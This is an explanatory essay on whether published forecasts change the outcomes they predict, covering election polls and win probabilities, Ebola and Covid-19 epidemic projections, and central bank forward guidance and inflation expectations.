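Morton and colleagues also report a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, the candidate who led on the mainland tended to do well in the western territories too, and afterwards this pattern reversed. This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on turnout. It consists of 60 observations from five territories in twelve rounds of voting, only four of which came after the reform.

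In those four rounds, each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead about four points smaller in the territories, which is hard to explain by voters' ignorance of the result. A simpler explanation is that the territories preferred the left, since the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led by five or six points in 2007 and the Socialist François Hollande led by one to three in 2012.

Brazil's 2018 presidential election provided a much larger natural experiment. More than 70 million voters had to identify themselves by fingerprint, and long queues formed where the readers failed. Anyone in the queue at closing time could still vote, so some people voted after officials began releasing results at 7 p.m. Brasília time. In the first round, the early count gave the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro nearly 49% and Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party 26%.

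About 8,500 of the country's 454,000 voting machines were still in use then. Adjusted for voters' age, education and other characteristics, Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher on these machines than on the others, and Haddad's was 7.4 points lower. In the second round, Bolsonaro's share was 11.8 points higher on about a thousand late machines.

Several details suggest that voters switched to the winner. The share of blank and spoiled votes barely changed, so Haddad's supporters do not seem to have given up in protest. Tactical voting cannot explain the second round, which had only two candidates. Annoyance at the queues does not explain the pattern either, because if anything Bolsonaro did worse on machines that closed late but before 7 p.m. The affected places had leaned towards the Workers' Party in 2014.

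But the effect looks too large to come entirely from voters seeing early results. A machine serves about 320 voters, and only those at the end of the queue could have seen any results. Without the effect, Bolsonaro would have had about 49% of the vote on the late machines, based on the second-round figures. Even if every late voter had chosen him, nearly a quarter of all the votes on those machines would have had to come after 7 p.m. to raise his share by 11.8 points. If only half of the late voters who would have chosen Haddad switched to Bolsonaro, nearly half of all the votes would have had to come that late. No one knows how many did, but some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the places with the longest delays and the rest of the country.

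Experiments that assign polls at random avoid this problem, and most of them find smaller effects. For *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (2017), Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,011 Danish voters, using invented newspaper articles. Some voters read that the Social Democrats, who then had about 21% support, had gained or lost five points. Others read that the Conservatives, at about 4%, had gained or lost two. A control group read nothing. For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. Most of the difference seemed to come from the reported gains, since reading about a loss had no statistically detectable effect compared with reading nothing.

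The Conservatives were far from winning, so a wish to back the winner cannot fully explain this bandwagon effect. Their apparent momentum may have mattered more. In six British survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants, people thought a party was more likely to win if its support had just risen to its current level than if it had been at that level all along, even when the rise was within the margin of error. In the 2017 British election, voters who saw polls in which Labour was gaining became more likely to vote Labour. But in 2020, Americans who saw polls with Joe Biden ahead in their state became less likely to vote for him.

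The Danish participants read one article and answered straight away. A simulated campaign is closer to a real one because people can look up policies and other information before they vote. *The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021) reports ten such experiments in six countries, with about 22,000 participants, only some of whom had access to polls. The leading party's vote share was about one percentage point higher among those with access, a difference that was not statistically significant.

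Roy and colleagues found a significant effect of about 3 points when the poll showed a large lead, though this was not clearly different from the effect of about 1 point for a small lead. The polls also moved people with no party loyalty about 4 points more than partisans. The second-placed party also gained about a point, and the third-placed party lost about a point. Tactical voting would produce this pattern, and it hurts small parties regardless of which large party it helps.

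The effect was larger in an online vote with real money. In Farjam (2021), *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. When they could see polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, while the middling and least popular options lost votes. The stakes were small, however, and people who barely know an organisation have more reason to follow the crowd than people choosing between parties they have known for years.

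Such averages can hide shifts in opposite directions. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace bandwagon voting to the mental shortcut of assuming that the majority is usually right, and underdog voting to a concern for fairness. If a poll prompts both reactions in different people, many votes may change with little effect on the result.

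### When the forecast is a probability

A traditional poll reports each candidate's share of the vote. Forecasting websites such as FiveThirtyEight, founded by Nate Silver, combine many polls and publish each candidate's chance of winning. In a two-way race the conversion is roughly

chance of winning = Φ((m − 50) / s)

where m is the candidate's expected percentage of the vote, s is the standard error of that estimate in percentage points, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is 52 and s is 2, the chance of winning is Φ(1), or 84%. A newspaper would report the same figures as 52% with a margin of error of four points, and might call the race a statistical tie. Both descriptions are correct, but 84% sounds much more like a settled race.

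In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret forecasts of vote share and chance of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate candidate who shared the reader's views. The forecast gave the candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both.

| What people saw | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
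|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% figure expected a landslide, partly because some readers confuse a candidate's chance of winning with her vote share. Across the whole experiment, 38% of participants gave the same figure for both.

Silver objected that the experiment showed the opposite of what Westwood and colleagues claimed, since people shown an 87% chance of winning estimated it at only 70% and were therefore underconfident. They did underestimate the chance of winning, but they also expected a much wider margin than the forecast implied, and a voter who expects a wide margin may see little point in voting. Vote shares, by contrast, make the outcome seem more open than it is.

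The two forecasts were not really equivalent, so it is hard to tell which format misled people more. Half of those shown only the vote-share forecast were given a two-point margin of error with it, and a candidate on 55% plus or minus 2 is almost certain to win.

Neither format clearly changed whether people said they would vote, and about 93% in every group said they would. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen ran similar experiments and also found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. Westwood and colleagues reply that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that an effect is hard to detect when nearly everyone says yes.

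They therefore designed a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 players received $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning that the researchers had generated at random.

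Players voted less often as the odds moved away from 50:50. Compared with even odds, a 70% chance of winning reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance reduced it by 6.9. Voting cost $1 and changing the result was worth $4, so a selfish player should have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above one in four. Players voted far more often than this rule implies. In a follow-up, they did not respond to whether 32 or 512 people were playing. They seem to have judged roughly whether the contest was close, and people may do the same in real elections.

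Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of showing people a forecast vote share, and conclude that probabilities are the more harmful format. Their game doesn't fully establish this, because the estimated effects per point were nearly the same. For each point the forecast moved away from 50, voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points with probabilities and 0.13 points with vote shares. The vote shares only ranged from 40 to 60, which made their effect much harder to measure. Vote shares also vary less than probabilities in real forecasts, though, since a few points of vote share correspond to a large change in the odds.

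Evidence from real elections is mixed. In field experiments that Westwood and colleagues review, postcards saying that a race was close had no effect on turnout, though nobody knows how many people read them. Phone calls telling people about polls that showed a closer race raised turnout among those the callers reached. None of the field experiments in the review tested the effect of giving voters win probabilities.

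Urminsky also points out that a published chance of winning distorts people's idea of the margin least when the race is close, which is when a few abstentions could matter. The distortion is greatest when one side is far ahead, and a very large number of people would then have to stay home to change the winner.

### Did forecasts cost Clinton the 2016 election?

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points, Wisconsin by 0.8 and Michigan by 0.2, and would have become president if she had won all three. She later said she didn't know how anyone would "ever calculate how many people thought it was in the bag".

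The margins were small enough to make the idea plausible. Clinton won a little under half the vote in each state, so even in Wisconsin she needed less than 2% more votes than she got. If real voters behaved like the players in the game, forecasts of 70% to 99% would have lowered turnout by 3 to 8 percentage points.

But the game also gives a reason to doubt that the forecasts caused Clinton's defeat. Players were just as likely to abstain when their team was behind as when it was ahead, and if Donald Trump's supporters had stayed at home in the same proportion as Clinton's, the forecasts would not have changed who won. For the claim to hold, the forecasts must have affected Democrats more. Westwood and colleagues have some evidence that they did. People who shared links to the forecasting sites on social media leaned left, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected one candidate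 to win "by quite a bit", a higher share than in other recent elections.

In the same survey series, people who expected a comfortable win were about 2.5 points less likely to vote between 1952 and 2016 than people who expected a close race. If 30% of Democrats had this confidence and it reduced their turnout by 2.5 points, Clinton lost about 1% of her potential voters. Those votes would have won her Michigan, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, where she needed about 1.5% and 1.7% more votes. This rough calculation tends to overstate the forecasts' effect, because it assumes forecasts caused all of the Democrats' confidence and ignores any Trump supporters who stayed home because they expected to lose. Forecasts could still have decided the election if they had an unusually strong effect in those states, but the national figures don't suggest that they did.

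To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which voters in the three states saw the forecasts, how their expectations changed, and whether official records show that they voted. They would still have to separate the effect of the forecasts from that of ordinary polls and commentary, which also had Clinton ahead.

The forecasts could also have affected the election by influencing a few powerful officials. James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress shortly before the election that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails, and later said he had been certain she would win. The Obama administration's confidence in her victory was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference. Comey and the administration may have had other reasons for their confidence, but if forecasts did influence them, a study of turnout would miss the effect.

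### Slanted polls and a faulty forecast

If polls can win votes, partisans have a reason to misrepresent them, and they can do it without inventing results. Twenty honest polls of the same race will differ by several points through sampling error alone, so a newspaper can mislead its readers by reporting only the ones that favour its side.

Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, in *Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, tested biased polls in laboratory elections with 375 participants, who voted over many rounds and so had a chance to notice the bias. Maniadis (2019), one of the researchers, reports in *Do biased polls skew elections?* that biased polls can affect who wins. The effect may be smaller on real voters, because they have party loyalties and other news to rely on, which people in a laboratory election mostly lack.

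A mistake by FiveThirtyEight showed that a false forecast can also move markets. At around 8:15 on the night of the 2018 congressional elections, its live model misread partial counts and raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives to 60%. On PredictIt, a betting market, the odds of a Republican victory rose above 50%. Yields on American government bonds also rose briefly, by two to four basis points, apparently because traders expected a Republican House to bring more spending and lower taxes, and so more inflation. The only open market was in London, where it was one in the morning, and little else was happening that could explain the move. FiveThirtyEight soon changed the model, and the Democrats won the House.

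Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts kept their influence after 2016. The timing supports them, although some traders may have misread the same partial counts independently of FiveThirtyEight. Polling stations in the western states were still open, but the episode provides no measure of any effect on voters. It does suggest that someone could profit from a false forecast without changing any votes. A trader who knew the published odds were about to jump could have bet on the Republicans beforehand and sold at the peak.

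## Did epidemic models prevent the epidemics they projected?

An epidemic projection can miss by a factor of ten or more if people act on it, whereas a poll may shift an election by a point or two. Infections multiply, so an early change in behaviour greatly changes the number of cases a few months later. Health officials also tend to publish their worst projections in the hope that people will act to prevent those outcomes.

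There is fair evidence that two famous projections, for Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020, led governments to do more. It is much less clear that they prevented most of the projected cases and deaths that did not occur. In Liberia, where the Ebola projection was furthest off, the epidemic was probably already slowing when the projection came out.

### From contacts to case numbers

An epidemic model sorts a population into groups, usually people who can catch the disease, people who are incubating it, people who can pass it on, and people who have recovered or died. It calculates how many people move from one group to the next each day. The result depends mostly on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. This is roughly the number of contacts a day, times the chance of infection per contact, times the number of days a person stays infectious. An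 epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if below 1.

Suppose 100 people have a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5. Ignoring immunity, the tenth round of infection brings about 950,000 new cases. If everyone cuts their contacts by a fifth, the reproduction number falls to 2 and the tenth round brings about 100,000, nearly 90% fewer. A 64% cut lowers the reproduction number to 0.9, and the tenth round brings about 35.

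The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did its Ebola calculations in an Excel spreadsheet. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, assumed that patients were infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, a patient in a treatment unit 0.02, and a patient isolated in the community 0.03. At first about 10% of patients were in treatment units and 8% were isolated elsewhere, which gives a reproduction number of

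6 × (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.3) ≈ 1.5

With 25% of patients in treatment units and 45% isolated elsewhere, the same calculation gives a reproduction number of about 0.65, so the epidemic dies out. The starting value was reasonable, since *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) reported 1.59 for Liberia from a separate model.

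A forecast is a claim about what will happen, including how people respond, while a projection is a claim about what would happen under a stated assumption, often that nobody does anything new. News reports regularly treat projections as forecasts. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues argue in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (2017) that any epidemic estimate reaching more than a few weeks ahead is really a scenario, because nobody can fully predict how people and governments will react.

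### The Ebola projection of 2014

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had reported 3,685 Ebola cases, and cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. On 23 September the CDC published a projection that, if nobody stepped up the response or changed their behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones.

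Meltzer and colleagues also estimated that isolating 70% of patients by late December would almost end the epidemic by that date, and that each month's delay would roughly triple the peak number of daily cases. They wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely once the promised aid arrived. The Durango Herald reported that the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, was "confident the most dire projections are not going to come to pass".

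The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases. People often compare that number with the CDC's estimate of 1.4 million, but this is unfair to the CDC because the estimate includes unreported cases and covers only two of the three countries in the reported total. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) allows a better comparison, using reported cases up to 27 December 2014.

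| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection for Liberia was 28 times too high, but the one for Sierra Leone was too low, even though both countries received help.

Several people close to events believe that the projection increased the aid. Frieden and a colleague wrote that it was "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response (Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*). Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization thought it had "galvanized countries", according to AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*. Chowell and colleagues, who did not work on the projection, call such early estimates "likely the catalyst" for the international effort. Total donations rose from about $155 million by mid-September to about $2.2 billion by March 2015,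 according to Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*.

None of this shows what donors would have done without the projection, since the reported cases were frightening enough on their own. The dates don't settle the question either. President Obama announced on 16 September, a week before the CDC released its figures, that he was sending 3,000 troops. But the CDC had been using the model internally since early September, so officials may have acted on the projection before the public saw it.

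### Why Liberia had so few cases

Even if the projection brought in the aid, the aid may not have stopped the epidemic. About half of Liberia's cases were in Montserrado County, which contains the capital, Monrovia. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) traces the decline there through three sets of records. Collections of dead bodies peaked in the week of 15 September, and admissions to treatment units peaked a week later. Ebola takes about six days to incubate and usually some days more to kill, so many of the people who died in the week of the first peak had caught it in early September. Transmission was therefore probably slowing before the CDC published its projection.

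In Lofa County, cases began falling even earlier, in late August. The government had closed schools and markets on 6 August, and the treatment centre in the town of Foya had grown from 10 beds to 100. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of the fall to the larger centre. In Monrovia, community leaders traced contacts and insisted on safe burials, usually after a neighbour had fallen ill. They were reacting to the disease itself and would have done so without any projection.

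The US-built treatment units, the most visible part of the American response, came too late. The first opened in November, and the eleven units treated 28 Ebola patients in total, with nine units treating none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* (2015).

The CDC later estimated that treatment units and community isolation, including safe burials, prevented 9,097 Ebola cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. The model had projected about 23,000 reported cases by the end of that period, but Liberia reported 6,525 (Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*). By the CDC's estimate, these measures account for a little over half of the difference. Some of that effect came from beds that opened in Monrovia in August, too early for the projection to have prompted them.

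The rest of the gap may come from the model. Chowell and colleagues found that Ebola grew more slowly than exponentially within individual districts, even in the Guinean district of Gueckedou in April 2014, before any large-scale response. More than 70% of infections could be traced to family or extended family, and each patient has a limited number of relatives to infect. The CDC's model had no such limit, so cases kept doubling. Over the 145 days from late August to 20 January, cases multiply by about 150 if they double every 20 days and by about 800 if they double every 15 days, both of which were within the CDC's range for Liberia. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that projecting only about three months ahead might be wiser.

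How well the model fits what happened depends on which scenario one picks. Frieden and Damon defend it with the scenario that assumed urgent action. They say it projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January, and 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. In another scenario from the 2014 paper, the extra isolation began on 23 September, and reported cases still climbed to 1,335 a day. Liberia's actual peak was about 600 a week.

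The size of a forecast's error can't show whether the forecast changed the outcome, because the projected cases fail to appear whether people heeded a sound model or ignored a bad one. A better check is how accurate the model was before the response could have affected case numbers. In mid-September the CDC's model was 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone, which is good for a forecast two weeks ahead but is little evidence of its accuracy at five months. Comparing it with less influential models also helps. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien) reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that most forecasts were too high, so the CDC's widely reported projection was not unusual in overshooting.

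### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on Covid-19. The team projected that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments and individuals did nothing, a scenario the report described as unlikely. The report's more important finding for British policy was that milder measures, such as isolating the sick and shielding the old, would still leave about 250,000 dead and overwhelm the hospitals. Only much stricter measures would avoid that.

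*How models change the world* (White, 2021) calls the report "pivotal" in Britain, where the government changed course within days and imposed a series of restrictions. The timing is consistent with that, but ministers were also under other pressure to act. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) traces how British newspapers covered modelling. At first modellers, ministers and journalists all stressed how uncertain the projections were, which justified waiting. As public pressure for action grew, they began to stress the timing of restrictions instead. Television was also showing hospitals in northern Italy filling up every night. The report may have persuaded ministers to impose restrictions, or it may have given them a respectable reason for restrictions they were about to impose anyway.

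On 31 March, the White House showed a chart projecting 1.5 to 2.2 million US deaths if nobody intervened and 100,000 to 240,000 if people kept their distance. Figures like Imperial's had clearly reached the president's advisers. But the White House had advised Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people on 16 March, the day Imperial's report came out, so the chart is better evidence of how officials justified the policy than of why they adopted it.

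van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, distinguish the report's possible influence on scientific advice, on policy and on individuals. The last is easy to overlook, because people can change their behaviour without waiting for a law. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used American mobile-phone data to compare visits to similar businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. In their 2021 paper they found that visits had begun to fall before the stay-at-home orders, and that the orders explained only a small part of the total fall.

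This means that the projection of 2.2 million deaths was never a realistic picture of America without lockdowns, but it doesn't show that projections scared people into staying at home. Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses fell more in counties that had reported more deaths, which suggests that people were reacting at least partly to the local epidemic. Their data cannot separate the effect of nearby deaths from that of projections in the news.

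### Omicron, when the government held back

In December 2021 Britain came closer to testing a projection under the conditions it assumed. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which the new Omicron variant would kill roughly 25,000 to 75,000 people in England by the end of April if the government added nothing to the rules on masks and home working that it had just announced. Government advisers warned that, without more restrictions, hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 a day or more.

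The government added no major restrictions in England, so this time the condition attached to the projection held. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day. Two things other than new laws could explain why this differed from the projection. The early scenarios assumed that Omicron was about as severe as the previous variant, but it was milder. Many people also voluntarily cancelled parties and meals before Christmas, some presumably because of the warnings. A projection "without further restrictions" still depends on an assumption about what people will do voluntarily, which was mostly missing from the public debate.

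### When bad news makes people give up

Alarming figures can also make people less careful. In an experiment published in 2022, Jesper Akesson and colleagues randomly assigned people in Britain and America to see either a high or a low expert estimate of how infectious Covid-19 was. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance. The researchers call this a fatalism effect.

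People who believe a disease is very contagious may reasonably decide not to reduce their contacts. Suppose someone would meet 20 infected people and could cut that to 10. If each meeting carries a 5% risk of infection, the cut lowers their overall risk from 64% to 40%, which is well worth some inconvenience. If each meeting carries a 30% risk, the cut lowers it only from 99.9% to 97%, which may not be worth it to them, although fewer contacts would still protect other people.

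The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, and how infectious a virus is isn't the same as how many people it will kill. It also didn't test how governments respond, and they can act on a frightening projection even if some citizens despair at it. But it shows that a grim enough message could help cause what it warns of. Officials who want people to take precautions probably need to tell them that the precautions work. The CDC's Ebola paper did this by giving the 70% target alongside the projection of 1.4 million cases.

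### Accurate or useful

To include the public's reaction, modellers would have to find a fixed point, in the terms of the 1954 argument, which is a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. Suppose there are 1,000 cases today and the reproduction number is 2.5, so that the third round of infection would bring 15,600 new cases if nobody reacted. Suppose also that people cut their contacts by 4% for every thousand cases in the published forecast. If officials publish 15,600, contacts fall by 62% and only about 800 cases follow. If they publish 6,400, contacts fall by 26% and about 6,400 cases follow, so 6,400 is the fixed point.

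The forecast of 6,400 is accurate, but publishing it leaves eight times as many people ill as publishing the other projection. An official who cares about health would rather publish the other one, even though it turns out wrong.

In some cases there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which officials impose distancing if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or less is followed by one. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing separate chances of an outbreak with and without distancing. Another option, which Boeken and colleagues take from earlier work on Covid, is to forecast only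 the near future, before new measures could have much effect.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude that a model's influence can make its predictions wrong, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic for the better. White adds that people disagree about which outcomes are desirable, so modellers should not build the effect they want into the model, though others may judge its effects afterwards. This restriction seems right, because officials use the same figures for planning. *Performative paternalism* notes that policymakers need to know how many patients will need critical-care beds before they can choose between measures. Liberia's empty treatment units show how a large overestimate can waste resources, although nobody could be sure in September 2014 that the beds would stay empty.

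Martin Meltzer, who led the CDC's Ebola modelling, disagreed. He did not regret the projection of 1.4 million cases, and told AP that "accuracy for the sake of accuracy is merely interesting." Aaron King, a disease researcher at the University of Michigan, replied that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions fail. In the invented epidemic above, if a run of false alarms left people only a quarter as responsive, publishing a forecast of 15,600 cases would be followed by about 9,400 cases instead of 800.

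## Do central bank forecasts bring about what they announce?

Unlike the CDC, which wanted its Ebola projection to turn out wrong, a central bank usually wants its forecasts to come true, and it publishes them partly in the hope that this will help. When it forecasts that inflation will return to 2%, it hopes people will believe this and set wages and prices accordingly. Morgenstern, by contrast, thought an authoritative economic forecast would defeat itself.

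Central bank forecasts bring about what they announce only some of the time. Investors follow central banks closely, but have sometimes bet against a published forecast and been right. Households change their expectations a great deal when researchers show them an official figure, but most of that change fades within months. The effect of a published inflation forecast on inflation itself is harder to measure.

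### Why a bank wants people to believe it

Expected inflation matters because firms and workers fix many prices and wages in advance. A union that expects prices to rise by 4% will ask for a rise of at least 4%, and an employer who expects competitors to charge 4% more can afford to pay it. Economists summarise this in the expectations-augmented Phillips curve:

π = πᵉ − a(u − u*)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is unemployment, and u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches what people expected. The number a measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment.

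Suppose inflation was 4% last year, everyone expects 4% again, and a is 0.5. To bring inflation down to 2% without changing expectations, the central bank must raise interest rates until unemployment is 4 points above u*. If it announces 2% and everyone believes it, inflation falls to 2% with no extra unemployment. If people give equal weight to the announcement and to last year's figure, they expect 3%, and the bank must raise unemployment 2 points above u*.

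The same example shows why an announcement is rarely enough by itself. If people give the forecast p a weight of c, and the bank leaves unemployment at u*, the response function is

R(p) = c × p + (1 − c) × 4

If c is below 1, 4% is the only forecast that comes true. A bank that announces 2% and does nothing else will be wrong, though inflation will move some way towards 2%. c would have to be exactly 1 for every announcement to come true. In practice, a believable forecast makes it easier for the bank to reduce inflation, but the bank still has to act.

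Expected interest rates matter too. A central bank directly controls only a very short-term rate, while companies and home buyers often borrow for years. The rate on a long loan is roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over its life, plus a premium for risk. If lenders expect rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% over the next five years, the rate on a five-year loan is about 2% before the premium. If the central bank convinces them that its rate will stay at zero for the first three years, the loan's rate falls to about 1.4%, although today's short-term rate hasn't changed.

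Economists call such statements about future rates forward guidance. It became much more important after the 2008 financial crisis, when several central banks had cut rates to around zero and could hardly go lower.

### Promises and outlooks

A central bank that says its rate will stay low may be promising to keep it low or just forecasting that it will do so. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, call the promise Odyssean, after Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and the forecast Delphic, after the Greek oracle.

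An Odyssean bank promises to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered enough to justify raising them. The prospect of cheap credit and somewhat higher inflation later encourages people to spend now. In an earlier draft, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), Campbell and colleagues point out that such promises are weak because the bank, by definition, prefers its normal policy and will be tempted to return to it once the economy recovers. Investors know this, and the bank has little except its reputation to hold it to its promise.

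Delphic guidance can backfire. In August 2011, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) announced that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates until at least mid-2013. A company could take this as a promise to keep rates low, or as news that the Fed expected two more bad years. If enough companies took it the second way and cancelled investments, the economy would stay weak and rates would stay low. The forecast of low rates would then have fulfilled itself by harming the recovery it was meant to help.

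Some economists think people treat the Fed's interest rate decisions as news about the economy, which they call the Fed information effect. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) found that forecasters raised their growth forecasts after an unexpected rise in rates, although standard theory predicts they should lower them because higher rates discourage spending. They argue that people infer from the rise that the economy is stronger than expected. By the same logic, a surprise promise of low rates would make people more pessimistic about the economy.

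Nakamura and Steinsson measured the surprise in each Fed announcement by the change in short-term market rates in the half hour around it. They compared it with that month's change in the Blue Chip forecast, an average of about fifty professional forecasts. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, reproduced the result for 1995 to 2014. When rates rose by a tenth of a percentage point more than expected, forecasters raised their growth forecasts by about 0.09 points.

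Bauer and Swanson have a simpler explanation. The surprise is measured over half an hour, but the forecast revision covers a whole month, in which other news comes out. If a bad employment report appears early in the month, forecasters may lower their growth forecasts, and the Fed may later cut rates by more than investors expected. The lower forecasts and the surprise cut would then occur together even if forecasters learned nothing from the Fed.

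The eight announcements that contributed most to the original result fit this account. Four came in months when the economy was clearly weakening, such as March 2001 and January 2008, and four when it was strengthening. After Bauer and Swanson controlled for economic news released before each announcement, the relationship reversed, as standard theory predicts. They also surveyed the 52 forecasters on the Blue Chip panel, who generally said they either ignored Fed announcements or revised their forecasts in the conventional direction.

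This criticism of the original comparison is convincing. Their argument that forecasters have little to learn from the Fed is weaker. It rests on the finding that the Fed's internal forecasts have been almost exactly as accurate as the Blue Chip average, but two equally accurate forecasters can make different mistakes and so learn from each other. The behaviour of professional forecasters is also poor evidence about people who never see an employment report.

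A small or occasional information effect is still possible. One study that Bauer and Swanson review found the effect between 2000 and 2003 but not afterwards. Another found little of it in the Fed's post-meeting announcements and more in its minutes and its chair's speeches. Ai and Hu (2025) built a model of the effect, and its predictions match how asset prices respond to what they measure as Fed information shocks. This supports their account of what such shocks do, but it isn't evidence that the shocks are common.

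Guidance may also have worked better once the Fed became more specific. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attribute the puzzling growth forecasts entirely to Delphic guidance. They estimate that the Fed would have done better to follow a fixed policy rule in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, after it began attaching dates to its guidance, its Odyssean promises appear to have boosted the economy and moved inflation closer to the target. These estimates rely on a model of what would otherwise have happened, so they are less secure than evidence from a natural experiment.

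D'Amico and King (2015) estimate that credible guidance has large and lasting effects on inflation and economic activity, and that these effects are larger when the guidance extends further into the future. Their estimates describe what happens when people's expectations of interest rates change, but a central bank's guidance may not change them.

### Telling households and firms

Most of the people whose spending and wage demands affect inflation pay little attention to central banks. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018 for *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022). Fewer than a fifth correctly said that the Fed was aiming for 2% inflation, and almost two fifths said it was aiming for 10% or more.

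The researchers divided people at random into nine groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read one piece of information. They asked people what inflation they expected before the reading, immediately after it, and again three and six months later. The table shows how far the average expectation moved, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

| What people read | Immediately | After 3 months | After 6 months |
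|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year was 2.3% | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Fed's target is 2% | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Fed forecasts 1.9% | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The Fed's full statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the Fed's decision | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| The US population grew 2% in three years | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

A change of one percentage point is large. Coibion and colleagues compare it with the Fed's first bond-buying programme, which cost about $1.7 trillion and lowered interest rates by an estimated third of a point. But many people forgot what they had read, and the effect faded. After three months, between two thirds and four fifths of the effect of the target and the forecast had disappeared, and after six months there was no sign that either had lowered expectations.

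The Fed's forecast changed people's own inflation forecasts about as much as a report of past inflation did. This suggests that the information mostly corrected people who didn't know the current inflation rate, and that few were relying on the Fed's ability to predict. Some of the effect wasn't a correction, since people who read the population figure, which has almost nothing to do with inflation, also lowered their forecasts by a fifth of a percentage point, perhaps because the number 2 had stuck in their minds.

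The changes in belief affected spending. For each extra percentage point of inflation people expected, their spending on food and other everyday goods was about 0.95% higher after three months and 0.86% higher after six. The figures come from purchases that households scanned at home, so they don't depend on memory. A central bank with its rate stuck at zero would welcome this, because it wants people to buy before prices rise.

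The same increase in expected inflation reduced the chance that a household bought a house, a car or another big-ticket item by about 1.5 percentage points, a less welcome result for a central bank trying to encourage spending. One possible reason is that Americans associate inflation with hard times. When respondents learned that unemployment was lower than they had thought, they expected less inflation, the opposite of what the Phillips curve implies. Someone who takes a forecast of higher inflation as a warning about their job may well put off buying a car.

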